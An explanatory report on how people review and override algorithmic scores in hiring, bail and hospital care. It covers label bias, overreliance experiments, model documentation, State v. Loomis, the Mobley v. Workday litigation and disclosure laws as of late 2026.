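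Participants probably followed the tool's recommendations more readily than they would at work, because the candidates were about equally good. A recruiter might object if the tool preferred a clearly weaker candidate. It helped a little to have participants first take a timed sorting test designed to measure unconscious associations between race and status, which made them 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

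Even experts show a similar problem in medical experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The test therefore measures how doctors respond to bad advice from a system that seems reliable, and real products may give bad advice less often. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another experiment, with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. The review adds that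 explanations from the AI do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Their median scores did not differ significantly (76% with the model and 74% without it), although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that in a later trial on treatment decisions, the model improved doctors' performance, but doctors using it still did no better than the model alone.

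These trials cannot show whether doctors supply missing context, because the doctors and the model worked from the same written case. During a visit, a doctor can notice that a patient is embarrassed about the price of a drug. More realistic tests have begun. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that arrived while doctors were still talking to a simulated patient, and it too found signs of overreliance.

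### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

A reviewer's private information is anything the reviewer knows about a case that is missing from the model's input. It might be relevant, such as a sister's promise to drive the defendant to court, or irrelevant, such as the defendant's resemblance to someone who reoffended last week. Either can lead the reviewer to override the model, so the number of overrides does not show whether they improve decisions.

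Comparisons should also separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases fewer people will usually see fewer missed court dates, even if the judge is no better at prediction. Suppose a judge and a model each release 700 of 1,000 defendants. They agree on 650 releases, and 90 of those people miss court. Each also releases 50 people whom the other would jail. If 8 of the model's 50 would miss court, its overall rate of missed court dates is 98 ÷ 700, or 14.0%. The judge's overrides lower that rate to 13.6% if 5 of the judge's 50 miss court, and raise it to 15.7% if 20 do.

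*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges in a large American city with an algorithm. It uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. At the same release rate, judges' overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by overriding it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

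The best judges seem to have used the kind of context that a court file lacks. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the best judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

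A biased outcome label can also make a good override look like an error. The hospital in the earlier example enrols patients with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A nurse there enrols a patient with a predicted cost of $7,000 because she knows he has missed care for lack of transport. He then costs $7,000, so her decision looks like a mistake when cost is the outcome, but a doctor who examined him would find that he needed the place. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, so uneven policing is unlikely to explain their findings.

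A trial could separate the effects of private information and bias by controlling what reviewers know. An employer might randomly assign applications to two groups of reviewers. One group receives only the file and the score, and the other also has a short phone call with the applicant. If the second group's overrides turn out better, the calls add useful information. Within the first group, the employer can send different reviewers copies of the same file, with the name changed on some of them. If overrides vary with the applicant's apparent race or sex by more than the usual variation between reviewers, they reflect bias. Every reviewer should record the reason for an override before anyone knows the outcome.

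The employer then needs outcomes for the applicants on whom the reviewer and the model disagreed. It could interview those whom only the reviewer chose and those whom only the model chose, without telling the interviewers which were which. If 30% of the reviewer's choices and 20% of the model's are actually suitable, the employer would need about 290 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The interviewers' own preferences could still distort the result, so it would be better to test applicants on the work itself.

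A court can test whether a risk score helps judges by randomly varying whether they receive it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a trial that did this and found that the score did not significantly improve judges' decisions about cash bail. The trial covered only one court, so its results are a poor basis for deciding how much discretion judges elsewhere should have.

### Four options to compare before adoption

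An institution considering a model should compare the model alone with current practice, the model plus a human reviewer, and a simpler rule. The simpler rule is worth testing because it may be nearly as accurate. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that formulas simple enough to work out by hand can do about as well as machine learning across a range of tasks. *Psychological AI* describes one way to make such a formula for predicting missed court dates: select a few inputs, fit a regression and round the weights.

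A points score as simple as Kentucky's can still penalise poverty, but anyone can see where it does so and argue for removing those points. A defendant gets 7 points for a new charge while another case is pending, and 2 each for an earlier missed court date, an earlier misdemeanour conviction and lacking a verified local address of at least a year. That makes 13, the top of the moderate range. Lacking a verified "sufficient means of support" adds 1 point and moves the defendant into the high-risk range.

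For a fair comparison, each option should select the same number of people from the same cases, and the institution should judge the results by the true outcome, separately for each group. Suppose a hospital has 100 places for 1,000 patients, and 50 patients in each of two groups need one. The results might look like this.

| Option | Patients in need reached, group A | Patients in need reached, group B | Staff hours |
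|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice (doctors refer patients) | 28 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 100 |
| Model alone (predicted cost) | 36 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 2 |
| Model with a nurse as reviewer | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 60 |
| Simple rule (number of chronic conditions) | 31 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 5 |

The model alone reaches more patients than current practice (54 against 48) but fewer in group B. Adding a nurse brings the total to 60. Group B gains seven patients and group A loses one, so the nurse probably supplies context that the billing records lack. The simple rule reaches 57 patients in 5 hours instead of 60. The hospital could reasonably choose either, or have the nurse review the rule's selections and spend the saved time phoning patients.

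To rank the four options, doctors can examine a random sample of the patients on whom the options disagree instead of all 1,000, because patients on whom all four agree cannot affect the ranking. The reviewer in the test should have the same time and information as in ordinary use, because a nurse with five minutes per patient will make different decisions from one with half an hour. The hospital should also repeat the comparison after adoption, because an early test may not show how people will use a model a few years later. Virginia's judges, for example, appeared to use their risk score less as time passed.

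## Telling users and affected people what the model leaves out

A nurse who reviews a cost score can correct its mistakes only if she knows that it predicts cost, and her screen may not show this. A score of 82 looks the same whether the developer trained the model on bills, diagnoses or doctors' examinations. An empty box on a form prompts someone to ask what belongs there, but a score from a model trained without information about transport doesn't show that this information is missing.

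### What a margin of error covers

Some products show a range beside the score, which users may take as a guide to how far they can trust the score. The range usually covers sampling error, the chance variation from having a limited number of past cases, but it does not cover label bias.

In the earlier example, patients with a need of 10 cost $10,000 in group A but only $7,000 in group B. If costs for these group B patients have a standard deviation of $4,000 and the model has learned from *n* such patients, the margin of error for the average is

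1.96 × $4,000 ÷ √*n*.

With 1,600 patients the margin of error is about $196, and with 160,000 it is about $20. More data narrows the range around $7,000 without moving it closer to $10,000.

A range for one patient's bill would be much wider because individual costs vary so much. It might include $10,000, but it would still be a range of possible bills, so the nurse could not tell from it that the score is too low for this group.

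A hospital could give her a second range that does account for the error in using cost as the label for need. Suppose interviews and outside research suggest that each unit of need leads to $600 to $900 of care in group B. A predicted cost of $7,000 then means 7.8 to 11.7 units of need for a patient in group B, compared with 7 for a patient in group A. The hospital would have to explain where the $600 and $900 came from, because nobody can check these assumptions against the billing file.

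### Who knows what

The information needed to interpret a score is usually split between people who seldom talk to each other.

| Person | Usually knows | Usually does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which label the model learned to predict | How staff at each site use the score |
| Buyer | How the institution treats people | Why the developer chose that label |
| User | Details of the case that are not on file | How the model's errors differ between groups |
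| Affected person | Their own circumstances | How the model treated everyone else |

Discrimination is especially hard to recognise when people don't know what happened to similar people from other groups. Suppose a job applicant has a 2% chance of an interview at each of 100 unrelated employers. The chance of getting no interviews is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A hundred rejections could therefore result from a biased tool, a crowded field or a poor match with the jobs, and the applicant couldn't tell which without that comparison.

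Publishing rates for each group would help, but readers can misunderstand them. In Alexander and colleagues' study of AI agents' everyday choices, participants often treated differences between groups as traits of the groups, despite reminders that every case was a simulation. Someone who reads that a model flags 17% of one district and 24% of another may likewise conclude that the second district is more dangerous. A report should therefore explain, alongside the rates, what the model predicts and how police, doctors or managers produced the label.

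### Datasheets, model cards and reports on labels

Researchers have proposed standard documents to carry this information from the developer to the buyer. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why it was created, whom it covers and how the data was collected and labelled. A model card is a short report on a finished model, covering its intended uses and its performance for different groups. Geiger and colleagues list several similar proposals, including "nutrition labels" for data.

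Such a document can be accurate and still leave out the main problem. "Label: total cost, from insurance claims" is a correct entry, but a busy reader may not realise that the model uses cost as a measure of illness. The developer needs to add a sentence explaining how the two differ.

Even a brief account of where labels came from can expose a serious mistake. Geiger and colleagues describe a model whose makers claimed it could recognise criminals from photographs of their faces. The photographs of criminals were mugshots, while those of other people came from a professional networking site. People rarely smile in mugshots, so critics argued that the model was actually detecting smiles.

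Published research often omits details about how data was labelled. Geiger and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 machine learning papers from 2013 to 2018, of which 141 presented a new model that sorted cases into categories. They judged that 103 of these relied on human labels, but had to infer this for 39 papers because the text was unclear. Fifty-eight papers, including some of those 39, relied entirely on human labels from earlier projects, so a reader would have to look up another source to learn who had made them. Of the 45 papers that appeared to include new human labels, only 6 reported having more than one person label the same item, which is how researchers usually check whether labellers agree.

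The reviewers also had trouble finding information that was in the papers. At least four people read each paper, and on average they all gave the same answer to a question only 48% of the time. They usually disagreed because some had found a detail that others had missed. A nurse between appointments will search less thoroughly than a research team, so the most important facts should be on the first page.

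This study shows why such documents are needed, but not whether they work, because researchers proposed datasheets in 2018 and model cards in 2019, too late to have much effect on the papers in the sample. Geiger and colleagues argue that a single standard form may be necessary but will not be enough, because fields produce labels in such different ways.

### Explaining a single decision

An explanation given to a rejected job applicant might identify an eight-month gap in employment as the main reason for a low score. This is useful if the gap is a recording error, because the applicant can correct it. But if the applicant was having cancer treatment, the explanation would not show whether the tool also screens out other people who have been ill, or whether employment gaps are related to job performance.

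A better notice would also tell the applicant what the tool was trained to predict and invite them to supply missing facts. It could read, "This tool estimates whether managers here would have hired you, based on their past decisions. It lowered your score because of a gap in employment. If the gap was due to illness, caring for someone or military service, you can reply to this message, and a recruiter who has not seen the score will read your application." The employer should separately publish how often the tool advances people from different groups, since nobody can work that out from one notice.

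Courts could use similar wording. "High risk of reoffending" could become "police rearrested 60 of every 100 people with similar records within two years". The second version is more precise and reminds the judge that police decided whom to arrest.

### A sample statement for a health score

The following statement is for a hypothetical hospital that uses predicted cost to select patients for extra care. It should appear beside the score, not in a separate manual.

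> **What this score leaves out**
>
> This score predicts how much the patient's insurer will pay for care over the next 12 months. It does not measure how ill the patient is or whether they would benefit from extra help, which is what the hospital wants to know. The model learned from two years of insurance claims, which leave out people who had no insurance or changed insurer during that time. The claims include patients who could not get to a doctor, but their costs may be low even if they were very ill. The score may therefore be too low for patients who lack transport, cannot take time off work, speak little English or distrust doctors. In a study of a similar score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment. The range beside the score covers chance variation in cost but not these problems. The hospital asks staff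 to consider any patient they know has gone without care for the programme, whatever the score, and to record their reason. The hospital has not yet compared this score with patients' actual health. By March 2027, doctors who cannot see the scores will examine 140 patients near the cut-off from each of two groups. If one group averages at least one more chronic condition than the other at the same score, the hospital will stop using the score to select patients.

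The statement gives the direction of the likely error. With only a warning that the score "may be biased", the nurse wouldn't know whether to move a patient up or down the list. The statement also commits the hospital to testing the score, with a date and a result that would count as failure.

The hospital should also test the statement. It could give 40 nurses the same 50 patient files and show the statement to 20 of the nurses, chosen at random. If the statement works, those 20 should select more of the patients whom doctors have independently found to be ill than the other nurses do, and not just because they select more patients overall. The hospital should not assume that a warning is enough, because in the hiring experiment with biased AI recommendations, people who could recognise the bias still did not fully resist it. If the hospital can replace the label with a better measure of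 illness, it should do that first.

### The secret score in State v. Loomis

An early American case on what defendants may know about such scores concerned COMPAS. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin, and the report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores. The judge cited the scores among other reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. According to Midpage's case summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the tool was proprietary, its scores were based on groups, and Wisconsin had not completed a study of whether it worked for defendants in the state. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score whose workings were a trade secret.

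In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant, the company behind COMPAS, emphasises that the judge had other, independent reasons for the sentence, so the score had not decided it. But the court let judges consider the scores at sentencing only if warnings about the tool's limitations came with them, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016).

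The required warnings cover the secrecy of the formula, the use of group data, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study, and concerns that such tools rate too many minority defendants as high-risk. They do not explain the difference between being arrested and committing a crime. A judge who reads them learns that the score may be unfair, but not why or by how much.

Publishing the formula would have let Loomis check whether officials had entered his record correctly and whether the tool had added up the points properly. But it would not have shown how closely police watched the people whose records the developer used to build the tool.

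### Mobley v. Workday

A major current case about hiring tools is a lawsuit against Workday, a California company whose software many large employers use to collect and sort job applications. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race.

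Mobley and three other named plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disproportionately screen out Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on data on employers' existing workers, which would lead it to favor applicants who resemble those workers. Workday denies this. It said in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its technology considers only job qualifications and that its own testing confirms the tools do not harm protected groups. It told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that customers keep full control of hiring.

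The plaintiffs and Workday disagree about what the tools learned from, and the answer may differ between features. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) cites Workday's description of one feature, Candidate Skills Match, as comparing the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reporting the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A tool that only compared two lists of skills would not need past hiring decisions as training labels. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the three features now in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data.

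#### What the court has decided

In July 2024, Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. As Labor and Employment Law Insights explains, she let Mobley continue with disparate impact claims, which allege that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software.

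In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard. At that stage, a judge considers whether the allegations are plausible and affect people in a similar way, but does not decide whether they are true. Approval only leads to the other applicants being notified of the case.

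In March 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, adds that Lin dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not explain how a screening tool could detect those conditions. The plaintiff then filed a more detailed version.

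On June 22, 2026, Lin let that revised claim proceed. The claim alleges that screening tools can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday would be responsible for its own part in screening applicants, whether or not an employer was also liable. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. She did not decide whether any of the tools was biased.

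Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both matters on March 9, 2027. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

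#### Why the evidence is so hard to assemble

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025) shows how little an applicant can find out, even with lawyers and a court's help. The plaintiffs asked for data showing which groups the people in Workday's tests of its models for bias belonged to. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this in a discovery order of May 2025.

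A year later, the court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias without letting the plaintiffs check how. Maatman and colleagues, who work for a firm that defends employers, advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of their testing to get the same protection. The court also considered that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, so a law requiring companies to report such tests might make them harder to keep secret.

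The plaintiffs also asked for records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. The court refused because Workday did not control those records. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the standard contract, under which each customer owns its content. But when the plaintiffs subpoenaed customers, some told them to get the data from Workday. The court encouraged everyone to work together on a solution.

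Workday now relies partly on these gaps, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age-discrimination collective action, and that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data do not include it. Without this evidence the case is harder to prove, but the tools could still be unfair.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But the plaintiffs joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their experiences cannot show whether the features made rejection more likely. A better test would compare the two groups of employers using all their applicants, which requires knowing the applicants' ages. Suppose that employers without the features interview 20% of applicants under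 40 and 17% of older ones, while employers with them interview 20% and 12%. The gap is 3 points without the features and 8 points with them, so the features might account for the extra 5 points, provided that the two groups of employers and their applicants are otherwise alike.

The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. But only some employers had turned on the disputed features, so the number of applications those features scored is unknown.

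### What the law requires companies to disclose

Many laws now address bias in automated decisions, but they focus on unequal results more than on what the model learned to predict. The table summarises the law as of December 2026.

| Law | Does it require group rates? | Does it require the label's origin? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Yes, published by sex, race and ethnicity | No |
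| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partly, in instructions for buyers | Yes, in technical files for regulators |
| Illinois, employment | No | No |
| Connecticut, employment | No | No, though employers must disclose categories of data from October 2027 |
| Colorado, high-risk systems | No | The 2024 law would have required summaries of training data, but a new law has replaced it |
| US federal health rules | No | Only in part, for some software |

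Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. Applicants can see the gap from this ratio, but not whether the tool learned from past hiring decisions, managers' ratings or a test of the work. The audits also do not have to cover age or disability, which are the basis of two of the main claims against Workday.

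*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. Officials had misrouted complaints and only superficially checked the audits that employers posted. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

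The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to explain what a model's label measures. It treats many tools for hiring, courts and medicine as high-risk, and their developers must document where the training data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. For a tool that uses arrest records to predict offending, an honest developer would have to disclose that arrests stand in for offences. However, this documentation is for regulators. Buyers get instructions that include known limitations, and people affected by some decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and later for AI in products such as medical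 devices, so developers should check which date applies to them.

In the United States, an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority, which leaves more enforcement to states and private lawsuits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Under Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, an employer's use of an automated tool is not a defense against a discrimination claim. From October 2027, employers there must also disclose a tool's purpose, the categories of data it uses and how it assesses people. An employer could comply by listing "work history and skills" without mentioning that the tool predicts managers' past choices.

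Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026. Mills describes the state's law as requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but does not distinguish the 2024 duties from the 2026 ones. The 2024 version would have required developers to give buyers a summary of their training data and how they checked its sources for bias, but the replacement may not include this requirement.

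Lawyers are also trying to use older laws to force disclosure. According to Mills, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, alleges that another screening company compiled profiles and scores of applicants without adequately informing them. The suit relies on consumer-reporting law, which was written for companies such as credit bureaus. If that argument succeeds, applicants may be able to see and correct the information behind a score, though they would still not learn how the tool treated other people.

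A 2024 US federal regulation bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about care. They must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. These rules leave a gap. The cost score in the health-cost study did not use race, so a hospital that searched only for tools with race as an input would have missed it.

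A separate federal rule covers predictive tools that come with certified health records software. Since January 2025, developers of these tools have had to let users see what a tool outputs, who was in its training data and what they did to make it fair. A hospital could learn from this that a score predicts cost, but not that some patients cost less because they cannot get care. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements. Hospitals can still ask for the information as part of their contracts. The best time to ask is before signing, when the seller has the most reason to answer.
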